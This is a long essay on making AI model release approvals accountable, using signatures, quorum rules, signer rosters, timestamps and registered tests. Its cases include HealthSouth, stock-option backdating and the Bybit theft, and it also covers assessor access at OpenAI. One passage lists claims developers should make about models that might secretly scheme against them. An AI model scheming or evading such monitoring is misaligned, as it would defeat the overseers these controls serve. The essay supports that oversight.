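HealthSouth, a hospital company in Alabama, was prosecutors' first big test of the new certificates. Prosecutors said it had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion since 1996. Its founder and chief executive, Richard Scrushy, and its finance chief, Weston Smith, both certified its accounts in August 2002.

According to the SEC's complaint of March 2003, senior HealthSouth officers who were worried about the certification requirement raised the inflated earnings with Scrushy in mid-2002, and he agreed not to insist on inflating them in future. Smith still signed the certification, but he went to the authorities the following March and pleaded guilty to charges that included false certification. All five people who had served as HealthSouth's finance chief were among the 15 former executives who pleaded guilty to crimes connected with the fraud.

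Scrushy became the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification under the act. Nobody disputed that he had signed, but his lawyers argued that his subordinates had run the fraud and lied to him. They attacked the former finance chiefs as criminals seeking lighter sentences. In June 2005, the jury acquitted him on all 36 counts. Four years later, a judge in a civil case, which requires less proof, found him responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

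The certificate helped to bring a finance chief forward but did not lead to the conviction of the chief executive, Scrushy. A digital signature would have made no difference, since it could prove only what everyone already accepted. Evidence of what Scrushy had received would have been more useful. If the finance chief had signed a warning and Scrushy had signed to confirm receiving it, he would have found it very hard to claim ignorance. People who take part in a fraud seldom create such records, so the arrangement works best when somebody objects early, before becoming complicit.

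### Signing first

For several years, some governments and companies thought that people would be more honest if they signed a form at the top instead of the bottom. In 2012, Shu, Mazar and colleagues published *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient and decreases dishonest self-reports in comparison to signing at the end*. In their field experiment, customers of a car insurer reported their mileage, which can affect the premium. Customers who signed a promise of honesty at the top of the form appeared to report about 10% more miles than those who signed at the bottom.

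In 2020, the five original authors and two colleagues reported that they could not reproduce the effect. Signing first made no difference in five experiments on the same idea, with 4,559 participants, or in a closer repeat of one original laboratory study, with 1,235. In 2021, the researchers behind the blog Data Colada found signs of fabrication in the insurance data. For example, the supposed mileages were spread almost evenly from 0 to 50,000, whereas real drivers cluster around typical distances. The journal retracted the original paper that year.

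These results concern where people sign, so they do not rule out every psychological effect of signing. But they remove what had looked like the best evidence for such an effect. A company that asks its chief executive to sign should expect the benefit to come from the evidence the signature leaves and the penalties attached to it.

### Many signatures and nobody responsible

Adding signers can also weaken each signer's sense of responsibility. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is to blame. Each can also assume that another has done the careful work. The head of safety may sign because the board will look at the release, while the director signs because the head of safety already has.

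In an experiment by Darley and Latané (1968), students heard over an intercom what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. This supports the worry that each signer will take less responsibility when others also sign, but signing a document is very different from responding to an emergency, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be.

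Drug companies have run into this problem. BioPharm International, a trade magazine, answered a reader whose auditor had complained about documents with up to ten reviewers. The documents listed every reviewer's name and title but did not define what each had reviewed. The magazine pointed to Part 11's requirement that a signature state its meaning. Even "review" is too vague when ten people write it, because it does not identify which part each person checked.

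The best reply is to have each person sign a particular claim. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that developers should be able to make about models that might secretly work against them:

1. Training did not reward such behaviour.
2. Strong tests found no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
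4. The developer would detect reasoning that led to it.

The head of training could sign and answer for claim 1, the head of testing could do so for claim 2, and those who run the monitoring could do so for claims 3 and 4. If the model turned out to have attempted sabotage during internal use, investigators would know whose claim had failed.

When four signers each vouch for a separate claim, all four could be right and the model could still be unsafe for a reason none of the claims covers. Someone therefore has to sign that the claims together justify release, and that should be the head of safety. Each additional signer is worth having only if the company can state a claim that this person alone will answer for.

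### What OpenAI staff tell Apollo

Apollo Research is one of the four organisations that OpenAI admitted as assessors in November 2026, and the terms it works under depend on who will vouch for a statement. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work essential. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a protocol on employee discussions and "attestation", a formal statement by which the company vouches for a fact.

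In an account reproduced by the newsletter thezvi, Apollo says it cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitor during part of a training run. If OpenAI attests to this, it is committed to the statement and cannot later dismiss it as one engineer's confusion. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for proof in the monitoring records. Without proof, Apollo can report that OpenAI refused an attestation, but cannot publish what the engineer said. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not whether it mattered.

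OpenAI has a fair reason for the rule, since employees can be mistaken and a passing remark is poor evidence. But the rule also lets the company being assessed control which spoken statements become public. A record signed by the engineer could reduce that control, because Apollo might then establish the fact from the record. OpenAI could still ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

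Fewer statements may reach this stage than the rule suggests. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it has a process for providing statements about what they learn informally. The three safety researchers the company had recently dismissed all objected that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

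By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about access. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had limited the work to one part of one model's training. OpenAI's Mark Chen said that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), neither side had publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused. Signed requests and refusals would let outsiders judge such disputes.

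Transluce, another of the four, has promised to publish the access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its complete, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, including results on internal models that the public will not see. A signed receipt from each committee member would establish when the directors learned of the findings.

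## Dual control, separation of duties and joint signatures

Even if the head of safety, the chief executive and a director can each honestly sign some statement about the test of 3 March, the company still has to decide whose signatures are enough, how to combine them, and who may replace a signer. Banks and armed forces were deciding how many people an action should require long before digital signatures existed, and the controls they devised are easy to confuse.

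### Controls that need more than one person

Separation of duties assigns the steps of a process to different people. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, Clark and Wilson (1987) argued that military rules, which mainly protected secrets, did not suit businesses, which mainly needed to prevent fraud and error. They recommended that businesses separate duties and use programs that limit how users can change data. In a purchase, for example, one employee might place the order, another record the delivery and a third authorise the payment. An employee who did all three could pay an invented supplier. Clark and Wilson accepted that the control fails if the employees conspire.

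At the fictional developer, the tester runs the twenty tasks, the head of safety makes the finding and the chief executive proposes the release. This separates their duties, but one person still controls each step. If a single administrator handles database corrections, they can change 14 to 8 without interfering in anyone else's step.

Dual control closes this gap by requiring two people to act together on a step. If a correction took effect only when both the tester and the head of safety had signed it, the administrator could not make one. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder recommended locks that need two keys, held by different people or organisations. With the keys held separately, they wrote, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the lock protects.

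Bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons both require two people to act. In an American missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. This restrains the crew but not the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's consent. An AI developer that copied the rule too literally would require two engineers to release each model together, even though both answer to the chief executive.

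Split knowledge concerns a secret, whereas dual control concerns an action. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* describes split knowledge as dividing a cryptographic key into shares, none of which reveals anything about the key. Dual control can exist without split knowledge. For example, two bank employees might both know the whole combination of a vault and have orders to open it only together, but either could disobey. If each knows only a share of the combination, neither can open the vault alone.

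The list of quorums also determines who has a veto, since a keyholder can block a release if and only if every quorum includes that keyholder. A head of safety who is missing from any quorum therefore has no veto, even if the job description grants one.

### Weights and code

AI developers already use dual control to protect model weights and the software around them. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommends it for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models, and reports that the company was introducing it. Nobody would have permanent access to critical systems. An employee who needed access would ask a coworker for it, give a business reason, and get it for a set time.

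In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for guarding model weights. Employees seeking access would have to respond to a prompt on a hardware authentication device, write a justification and get another employee's approval. The plan also called for mandatory code review of production software, so a second engineer would read each change before it took effect.

Parts of this would work for safety approvals. An approval could cover one model and one use, and lapse if the company did not act on it by a set date. A hardware device would make it harder for malicious software to sign in a director's name. Code review tools show the reviewer which lines a change affects. If corrections to safety records went through a similar tool, the head of safety would see "14" struck out and "8" in its place.

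The human side of dual control transfers less well to release decisions. A coworker approving access to the weights has to judge whether the request is genuine and routine, which may take a minute, while a director approving a release has to judge the release itself, using information supplied by the people who want it.

Anthropic did not claim that these controls would stop its most capable insiders. In May 2025 it amended its scaling policy so that the security standard the 2024 plan was meant to meet no longer covered sophisticated insiders, a group that would presumably have included a chief executive determined to get around a control. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

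### Separate signatures on one record

The simplest way to sign jointly needs no new mathematics.

1. Software computes a hash of the test record together with any dissents.
2. Each keyholder signs that hash together with a statement of what the signature means.
3. The release system looks up each signer's public key in the signer roster, which is the signed list of who holds which key and what quorum the company requires.
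4. If the valid signatures make up a quorum, the system accepts the approval.

The keyholders can sign in different places on different days, and anyone with the roster can see who signed.

Separate signatures take a little more storage. In Ed25519, a common system, each signature takes up 64 bytes, so three take up 192. A company that approves a few models a month would not notice. Cryptocurrency networks copy every transaction to thousands of computers, so they have a much stronger reason to combine several people's consent into a single short signature.

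### Sharing one key among several people

A group can also share a single key. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's method gives each scientist one number instead.

Shamir's secret sharing relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line. In this example, any two of three keyholders should be able to recover the key. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by 17, so 19 becomes 2 and −1 becomes 16. Real systems replace 17 with a prime number about 77 digits long.

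1. Let the secret key be 7. A computer picks a random slope, say 6, and forms the line f(x) = 7 + 6x. The key is the value of the line at x = 0.
2. The head of safety receives f(1) = 13. The chief executive receives f(2) = 19, which becomes 2. A director receives f(3) = 25, which becomes 8.
3. The computer erases the key and the slope.
4. Later the head of safety and the chief executive combine their shares. Going from x = 1 to x = 2, the line moves from 13 to 2, a change of −11, which is 6 after division by 17. That is the slope. Stepping back from x = 1 to x = 0 gives 13 − 6 = 7, the key.

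Without another share, the head of safety knows only that the line passes through 13 at x = 1. For every possible key from 0 to 16, exactly one slope fits, and the computer was equally likely to have picked any of those slopes. So a single share gives no information about the key, however much computing power its holder has. To require three people instead of two, the computer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. For larger numbers, it uses polynomials of higher degree.

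Shamir's example was signing company cheques. Each executive would carry a magnetic card holding one share of the company's signing key. A machine would accept any three cards, rebuild the key, sign the cheque and then destroy its copy. Shamir noted that the machine would not need protection against inspection, because it stores no secrets between uses.

The company would still have to protect the machine against alteration. The whole key exists inside it for a moment, and an administrator who has changed the software to keep a copy can sign anything from then on without the executives. Shared keys suit rarely used backups better than monthly approvals.

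### Signing without assembling the key

Threshold signatures remove that danger. Each keyholder uses a share of the key to calculate part of a signature, and the parts add up to a complete one. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely studied method.

FROST builds on the Schnorr signature. To make one, a lone signer with private key s picks a random number k, to use only once, and publishes a commitment to it, a value from which nobody can feasibly work out k. The signer then hashes the commitment, the public key and the message to get a number c, the challenge. The main part of the signature is:

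z = k + c × s

In the previous example, the head of safety holds the share 13 and the chief executive holds 2. For this pair, 2 × 13 − 1 × 2 = 24, and the key is the remainder after dividing by 17, which is 7. The multipliers 2 and −1 depend only on which keyholders take part, so each signer's device can work out its own.

1. The head of safety's device picks the random number 4 and the chief executive's picks 9. Each sends only a commitment to a coordinator, a computer that passes messages between them.
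2. The coordinator sends both devices the record and the two commitments. Each device hashes them with the group's public key and gets the same challenge, say c = 5.
3. The head of safety's device calculates 4 + 5 × 2 × 13 = 134, which becomes 15. The chief executive's calculates 9 − 5 × 1 × 2 = −1, which becomes 16. Both send in their results and erase their random numbers.
4. The coordinator adds 15 and 16 to get 31, which becomes 14.

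Someone who held the whole key, 7, and used the random number 4 + 9 = 13 would have calculated 13 + 5 × 7 = 48, which also becomes 14. The result is an ordinary Schnorr signature, and no device worked out the whole key. The real method gives each signer two random numbers and ties them to the message and the list of participants, which blocks a forgery attack on earlier designs.

Joint control of a key depends on how the shares are created as well as on how the keyholders sign. Connolly and colleagues allow for a trusted dealer, who creates the key and hands out the shares, or for distributed key generation, in which the participants create the shares together and nobody ever sees the whole key. If the company's IT department acts as dealer, it can keep a copy of the whole key, and the chief executive could then ask IT for that copy instead of going to the keyholders.

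The coordinator is less dangerous because it holds no secrets and cannot forge a signature, even if someone has taken it over. But it chooses the message and the participants. If any three of five keyholders may sign, a chief executive whose staff run the coordinator could leave the head of safety out of every signing. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check each message themselves, because otherwise their devices may sign whatever arrives.

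FROST can identify a participant who sends a faulty partial signature but not one who refuses to take part, so the company would need signed dissents to record a refusal. The method is specified in an informational document, not an internet standard. A powerful enough quantum computer could break it, so a company that wanted to use its approvals as evidence in twenty years would have to plan for that.

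### Hidden signers

An ordinary threshold signature does not show who made it. The chief executive and the director could have signed the record of 3 March, and it would verify in the same way with the same public key. In *Efficient Accountable Multisignatures*, Poelstra (2015) calls such signatures "signer indistinguishable". Someone who does not know how the keys are set up cannot even tell that a group made the signature.

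Cryptocurrency owners may want to hide which keyholders signed, but for safety approvals this would be a serious fault. Suppose three of the five keyholders jointly sign "8 of 20, below threshold", and the model later causes harm. Each of the five can claim that the others signed. A head of safety who refused to sign could not prove it from the signature, and the other four may well prefer to blame that person.

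Adding the signers' names to the document would make things worse, because the quorum controls the text. The chief executive and two directors could sign a record that reads "approved by the head of safety and two directors". The signature would be valid, and the head of safety would seem to have approved the release.

*Accountable-Subgroup Multisignatures* (Micali, Ohta and Reyzin, 2001) formally defines a scheme in which any subgroup can jointly sign a message and anyone can verify which members signed. Each member has a separate key pair. The verifier takes the list of supposed signers, combines their public keys and checks the joint signature against the result. If the list names someone who did not sign, the check fails.

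Boneh, Partap and Rotem, in *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures*, report that accountable schemes are common in finance, where institutions have to hold signers to account. Keyholders who leave a company may keep their old shares, and three of them could together have enough to sign. To address this, Boneh and colleagues built the first accountable schemes that let a group replace all its shares while keeping the same public key. The old shares then become useless, provided that no attacker gathered enough of them from before the change.

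In hybrid schemes, the public sees an ordinary signature and the holder of a tracing key can discover who made it. These schemes might suit directors who fear harassment if their names appear on a release. But a chief executive who held the tracing key could keep the signers' identities from an investigator.

Even an accountable joint signature seems a poor fit for safety approvals. All the signers sign the same message, but the tester, the head of safety and the director have different things to vouch for. The signers also have to communicate with one another to produce it. Separate signatures avoid both problems, and the extra bytes they take up hardly matter to a company.

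### Any three of five, or named roles

The rule in the 3 March example is role-based, requiring signatures from the head of safety, the chief executive and at least one of the three independent directors. The usual alternative is a t-of-n rule, under which any t of n keyholders form a quorum. With the same five people, the natural choice would be 3-of-5.

Shamir showed that when a key requires t of n shares and n = 2t − 1, the group can lose t − 1 shares and still use the key, while a thief who steals t − 1 shares cannot. A 3-of-5 rule therefore still works securely if two keys are lost or two are stolen. The rule is also easy to explain, and no single keyholder can block a decision.

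But it treats the keyholders as interchangeable. There are ten ways to choose three people out of these five:

- The head of safety, the chief executive and one director: 3 ways
- The head of safety and two directors: 3 ways
- The chief executive and two directors: 3 ways
- All three directors: 1 way

Four of the ten combinations leave out the head of safety. A chief executive who persuaded two directors could release the model over the head of safety's objection, and the approval would be valid under the company's rules. The role-based rule allows only the three combinations on the first line, one for each director. These are its minimal quorums, the smallest sets of signers that can approve a release.

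| | 3-of-5 | Role-based rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal quorums | 10 | 3 |
| Minimal quorums without the head of safety | 4 | 0 |
| Minimal quorums without the chief executive | 4 | 0 |
| Minimal quorums without any director | 0 | 0 |
| Who can block a release alone | Nobody | The head of safety or the chief executive |
| Lost keys that would halt approvals | Any three | The head of safety's, the chief executive's, or all three directors' |

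The role-based rule is also simpler than it sounds. Three padlocks could enforce it, one opened by the head of safety, one by the chief executive and one by any director. The 3-of-5 rule would need ten padlocks, and each of the five people would carry six keys.

Companies that guard cryptocurrency have faced the same choice. *State of the Art of Private Key Security in Blockchain Ops* (Rivas, 2025), from the security firm NCC Group, treats a rule such as 3-of-5 as the bare minimum. That may be enough for a small organisation, but larger ones usually want approval from several departments, for example two people from operations, one from finance and one from security.

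Shamir's method can also enforce a role-based rule, because some people can hold more shares than others. In his example, a company president holds three shares, each vice-president two and each other executive one, and a signature needs three. The president can then sign alone, which a safety approval should prevent. A different allocation can require both the head of safety and the chief executive. Suppose they get three shares each, three directors get one each, and a signature needs seven. If either officer is missing, the other four people hold only six shares. The two officers together also hold six, so they need a director. Poelstra credits Boneh with a more general result, that joint signatures can follow any rule under which adding a signer to a valid quorum leaves it valid.

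The chief executive's veto does little to prevent a hasty release, since the chief executive is the one who wants it. The signature is still worth requiring because it comes with a statement about other test results.

Under the role-based rule, if the head of safety loses a key or falls ill, no release can go ahead until someone with authority replaces the key, so the company needs deputies. The rule also gives the chief executive one obvious person to pressure, whereas under 3-of-5 the chief executive could ignore the head of safety and try to persuade two directors. Neither rule helps if all the necessary signers can be persuaded, but the role-based rule at least ensures that they include the person most likely to know about the score of 14.

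### Who may change the signer roster

The easiest way around either rule is to change the roster. Suppose an administrator replaces the head of safety's public key with one whose private key the chief executive's assistant holds. When the assistant signs "below threshold", the release system checks the signature against the roster and accepts it as the head of safety's, though nobody has stolen a key or broken any cryptography. The administrator could also add two compliant vice-presidents as keyholders, or change "3-of-5" to "1-of-5".

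Saltzer and Schroeder described the general problem with a user named O'Hara and a file named X. To find out whether O'Hara can get at the file, one has to check whether he has permission, whether he can change the permissions, whether he can change who may change them, and so on. For the chief executive, the chain might run through an administrator, the administrator's manager and a chief technology officer, all of whom the chief executive can instruct.

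Rivas's working rule for cryptocurrency is that any change to the approval policy must be approved under the current policy. If a database administrator can edit the policy, the system must reject the edited version until the approvers have signed it with their own keys. Rivas also wants the system to refuse any action the policy does not expressly allow, so that deleting a line from the policy cannot permit anything new.

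The Update Framework, a design for distributing software updates safely, has a well-developed version of this. Its top-level file, called root, lists the public keys for each role in the system and the number of signatures each role needs, including the root role itself. Applied to the company's roster, the procedure would work like this:

1. The roster in force is version 4. It names the five keyholders, the rule for approving releases and the rule for changing the roster.
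2. A director retires, and the company drafts version 5 with the new director's public key.
3. Enough keyholders sign version 5 to satisfy the rule for changes in version 4. This stops outsiders, or insiders without authority, from appointing themselves.
4. Enough keyholders also sign it to satisfy the rule for changes in version 5. This shows that the people now in charge of the roster really hold working keys, so the company does not lock itself out.
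5. Anyone who trusts version 4 checks both sets of signatures and then trusts version 5. Nobody may skip a version, so every change has to pass the test.

Each root file also has an expiry date. Without one, an administrator could withhold version 5 and keep using version 4 after the board had removed a keyholder.

The procedure protects only people who start from a genuine roster. Software that uses The Update Framework usually comes with a trusted root file built in. The company's own release system has no such protection, because the chief executive's staff could reinstall it with a false first roster. An auditor or regulator should therefore hold a copy of the first roster and every later one, and each approval should include the hash of the roster in force when the keyholders signed. An investigator could then check the approval against the rules that applied that day rather than the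 company's current rules.

Signers also have to notice when a request changes the roster. Rivas recommends that signing software translate each request into plain actions and highlight dangerous ones, such as a change of owner. A director who sees "version 5" on a small screen may approve it as routine, but "Replaces the head of safety's key" would be harder to miss.

Dismissals make it hard to decide who should control the roster of signatories. If the roster could change only with the head of safety's signature, a head of safety dismissed for good reason could block a successor indefinitely. If the chief executive could change it with the help of one director, the chief executive could dismiss the head of safety on 4 March, install a more agreeable successor on 5 March and release the model on 10 March. The release rule would look as strict as before, but in practice it would be only as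 strict as the rule for changing the roster.

### An arrangement for the test of 3 March

The company in the example would do best to keep the role-based rule for releases and let any three of the four keyholders other than the chief executive change the roster. The three directors together could then replace the head of safety, and the head of safety and two directors could replace the remaining director. The chief executive and two directors could not replace anybody, although under a plain 3-of-5 rule the same three could release the model outright.

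Under this arrangement, the chief executive could still dismiss the head of safety on 4 March, but until all three directors had accepted a successor, the old key would stay on the roster and no release could go ahead. A single director who wanted to know why the head of safety had left could hold up the change. The roster rule also lets the other three keyholders replace a lost key.

Clark and Wilson's model is stricter. Under it, whoever decides what others may do should not also be able to do it, but here the directors both control the roster and sign releases. A company with more independent people available could give some of the roster keys to an outside body, such as a trust like Anthropic's. With five keyholders the overlap seems acceptable, since three of them still have to agree to a change and an outside auditor would have a copy of it.

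Each keyholder would add a separate signature covering the test record, the dissents and the current roster. The tester and the head of safety would both have to sign any correction to a test result, and the log would keep the old entry beside the new one. If customers want a single company signature on the released model, the company can add one, which could use a threshold key, after the release system has checked the separate approvals.

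Under these rules, an administrator who changes 14 to 8 in the database changes only a copy of the signed record. To release on 10 March with a valid approval, the chief executive would need the head of safety to sign, or all three directors to appoint someone who would sign.

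## Forging, rewriting, omitting and bypassing

A chief executive who cannot get a valid approval may find another way to release the model on 10 March. The table lists eight things a single executive could try under three arrangements. In the first, a company server signs everything with one key. In the second, each keyholder has a personal key and the company requires signatures from particular roles, but keeps all the records itself. In the third, signers or outsiders also receive a copy of each record when it is made.

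"Prevented" means the attempt fails the checks. "Revealed" means somebody who looks can discover the attempt, though perhaps after the release. The entries for personal keys assume the company has never had access to the private keys.

| What the chief executive does | One company key | Personal keys by role | Personal keys, with copies held elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forges the head of safety's approval | No protection | Prevented | Prevented |
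| Alters a signed record | No protection | Revealed, because the signatures no longer match | Revealed, and the original survives |
| Destroys a record | No protection | No protection, unless records are numbered | Revealed, and the original survives |
| Adds a backdated record | No protection | Prevented, unless the other signers help | Revealed, even if the other signers help |
| Leaves an adverse test out | No protection | No protection | Revealed only if somebody outside has the result |
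| Misleads the signers | Unnecessary, since nobody else signs | No protection | Revealed if somebody compares the approval with the evidence |
| Releases with no approval | No protection | Revealed to anyone who asks for the approval | Revealed to anyone who asks for the approval |
| Changes the signer roster | No roster to change | Prevented if other keyholders must sign changes and the release system uses the genuine roster | As with personal keys alone, and a false roster will not match the copies |

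### Forged, altered and deleted records

Personal signing keys work best against forgery. If someone without the head of safety's private key invents an approval, or changes a figure in a signed record from 14 to 8, the signature check fails.

Both protections work only if someone runs the check. Cryptography does not protect a director who reads a PDF with the head of safety's name typed at the bottom. The software that displays safety records should therefore verify every signature automatically and mark any record that fails.

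Deletion is harder to catch, since the signatures disappear along with the record. Numbering the records helps, because a jump from record 41 to record 43 shows that somebody has removed record 42. To hide the gap, the chief executive would have to renumber record 43, and its signers would have to sign it again. Deleting the newest record leaves no gap, however, so on 4 March numbering alone would not protect the score of 14, but a copy held by a director would.

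Backdating is possible because signers state the date themselves. The software includes the time t in the data it signs, but the signature does not prove that t is correct. A chief executive and a willing director could sign an approval on 20 March and date it 9 March.

### Backdated stock options

Stock option grants at American companies have shown how easily directors' signatures can end up on documents with a false date. An option gives an employee the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant, so a lower price that day means a larger profit. In the 1990s and early 2000s, many companies backdated grants to a day when the share price had been low.

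Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated or Manipulated?*, estimated that companies had backdated or otherwise manipulated 13.6% of the options they granted to top executives between 1996 and 2005, and that about 29% of companies had done so at least once.

The paperwork made backdating easy. Delaware lets directors act without a meeting if they all consent in writing. Collecting the signatures could take days or weeks, and the document might take effect "as of" an earlier date. Sometimes this was innocent, because the directors had already made the decision and were only recording it. In September 2006 the chief accountant of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accepted that an earlier date could be right if the company had settled the terms and the recipients by then. But "as of" dating also let a company choose a date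 with hindsight, even when every director's signature was genuine.

Apple granted its chief executive, Steve Jobs, options on 7.5 million shares and dated the grant 19 October 2001, when the share price was $18.30. It did not settle the terms until 18 December, when the price was $21.01. Its records described a special board meeting on 19 October, but Apple acknowledged in December 2006 that the meeting never took place. The SEC accused Apple's former general counsel, Nancy Heinen, of signing the fictitious minutes. She paid $2.2 million to settle the case in 2008, without admitting or denying the allegations.

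Independent directors did not reliably prevent backdating. In 2008 the SEC accused three former outside directors of Mercury Interactive, a software company, of recklessly approving backdated stock option grants. They settled for $100,000 each without admitting or denying the claims.

Quick reporting to an outsider seems to have helped more. From 29 August 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required companies to report executives' option grants to the SEC within two business days. Previously they could often wait until after the end of the financial year. Heron and Lie estimated that the share of unscheduled, market-price grants that were manipulated fell from 23% to 10%. The accounting scandals of that year may explain part of the drop, but an earlier paper by the same researchers suggests the deadline also contributed. *Does Backdating Explain the Stock Price Pattern around Executive Stock Option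 Grants?* (2007) found that the suspicious price pattern had vanished for grants reported within a day but persisted for those reported later, and tended to be stronger the longer the delay.

An AI developer could send the hash of each approval record to an outside timestamp service on the day it is signed. The release system would reject any approval whose stated date and outside timestamp were more than a day apart. An approval dated 9 March but timestamped 20 March would fail, even if all five keyholders had signed it.

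### Unchanged, true and complete

Signatures protect what people signed, but they do not ensure that it is true or complete. If the tester miscounts and signs "8 of 20", the record still passes verification. If the chief executive orders an easier test and everyone signs the result of eight completed tasks, the record passes verification and is also true. If nobody mentions the test of 3 March, the remaining records may all be accurate and correctly signed.

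Omission is the most serious gap for safety records because it requires no false statement. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings. They propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers, of which only the highest would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026, they judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible.

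Research on drug trials shows how far omission can distort a set of mostly accurate documents. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) compared 74 trials registered with the FDA with what medical journals had published. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published all but one of those. Among the other 36 trials, 22 went unpublished and 11 were published in a way that, in the researchers' view, made them look positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA considered only 51% of all 74 positive.

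Turner and colleagues could count the missing trials because drug companies had to register with the FDA any trial they intended to use in support of a marketing application. The FDA therefore had a list of these trials before anyone knew the results. No outside body keeps such a list of most AI developers' internal tests.

### Recording tests before and during the run

A company can apply the same idea by numbering each test before it starts. For example, a tester might open test 57 on 3 March, record the model and the twenty planned tasks, and send a hash of that entry to someone outside the company. The entry would later need either a result or a signed explanation of why the team abandoned the test. If the chief executive ordered an easier test on 6 March, it would become test 58, and the release approval would have to list both tests.

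It is reasonable to register only the tests on which the company's published thresholds depend, because an AI team may run hundreds of informal experiments, many of them broken, and a director who received them all would learn little. An executive could then keep an unwelcome test off the register by calling it "exploratory", so the chief executive should still have to sign the statement that they know of no other result that would change the finding.

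The raw results also need to be signed, as early as possible. CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as it exists, because an insider could tamper with it between the end of training and publication. For the test of 3 March, the testing software would save the model's full answers to all twenty tasks in a file. The tester would sign the file that day, before anyone had written a summary, and send a copy to a director or an auditor. Anyone with the file could then recount the fourteen successes, or argue that two of them should not count.

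This still requires trusting the tester and the testing software. Someone could change the software to give the model less time or quietly drop tasks. Recording the software's version and settings in the same file would at least let an outside assessor repeat the test.

The file should also contain a hash of the model's weights. Otherwise the company could test one version and release another. Developers often have honest reasons to change a model after testing it, such as adding safeguards, and the hash shows only that two versions differ, so the company's rules have to state which changes require a new test.

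### The Bybit theft

All of this helps only if signers see what they are signing. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, then the largest theft of its kind. The FBI blamed North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that needed several people's signatures, and the thieves did not steal any of the signers' keys.

Bybit used a web page run by another company, Safe, to prepare and sign transactions. Safe's account and the security firms that investigated the theft describe the following steps:

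1. Early in February, the attackers took control of a Safe developer's laptop and, through it, gained access to the company's cloud storage.
2. On 19 February they replaced part of the code that Safe's web page sent to users' browsers. The new code did nothing unless a transaction came from a wallet they were targeting.
3. On 21 February, Bybit's staff prepared a routine transfer. The page displayed that transfer, but sent a different transaction to the signers' hardware devices.
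4. Three signers approved it. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last.
5. The transaction they had really signed replaced the software controlling the wallet with the attackers' own, which let them take about 400,000 ether and other tokens.
6. Two minutes later, the attackers put the original code back on Safe's servers.

The signatures were genuine and the quorum was complete. Requiring three signers gave little protection because all three relied on the same web page, and their hardware devices did not show the transaction in a form they could easily check. A fourth signer relying on the same page would probably have made no difference.

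At an AI developer, the chief executive's staff may run the software that displays the records. The head of safety's screen could show "14 of 20, continue testing only" while the signing device receives an approval to release. To guard against this, each signer can get the record by a separate route, such as directly from the tester, and calculate its hash on a separate machine. If the signing device shows a different hash, the signer refuses to sign.

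Rivas recommends simulating a transaction before anyone approves it, so that approvers see its effects as well as its wording. For a model release, the device might show "Makes this model available to all customers from 10 March". Rivas also wants only authorised people to propose items for signature. That would have been useful against Bybit's attackers, but it does not help when the chief executive makes the misleading proposal.

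A chief executive can also mislead signers without touching any software, by falsely telling a director that the safety team has dealt with a problem. Requiring each approval to include the test results and any dissents lets the director check this, though the rule can't ensure that the director reads them. How far signers can resist pressure from the person who employs or appointed them is a separate problem.

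### A release system that refuses

So far, the company's rule would only show that an approval was missing. Nothing would stop an engineer from putting the model on the servers anyway. To prevent that, the company has to build the rule into its release system:

1. Before a server loads a model for customers, the release system calculates the hash of the model's weights.
2. It looks for an approval that covers that hash and that use.
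3. It checks the signatures, the dates and the list of tests, and looks up the keyholders in the current roster.
4. If there is no quorum, it refuses to load the model and sends every keyholder a notice of the attempt.

CoSAI advises companies to make such checks as close as possible to the moment of use, for example just before software loads a model from disk into memory. If a company checks the approval a week earlier on a different server, someone has time to swap the files.

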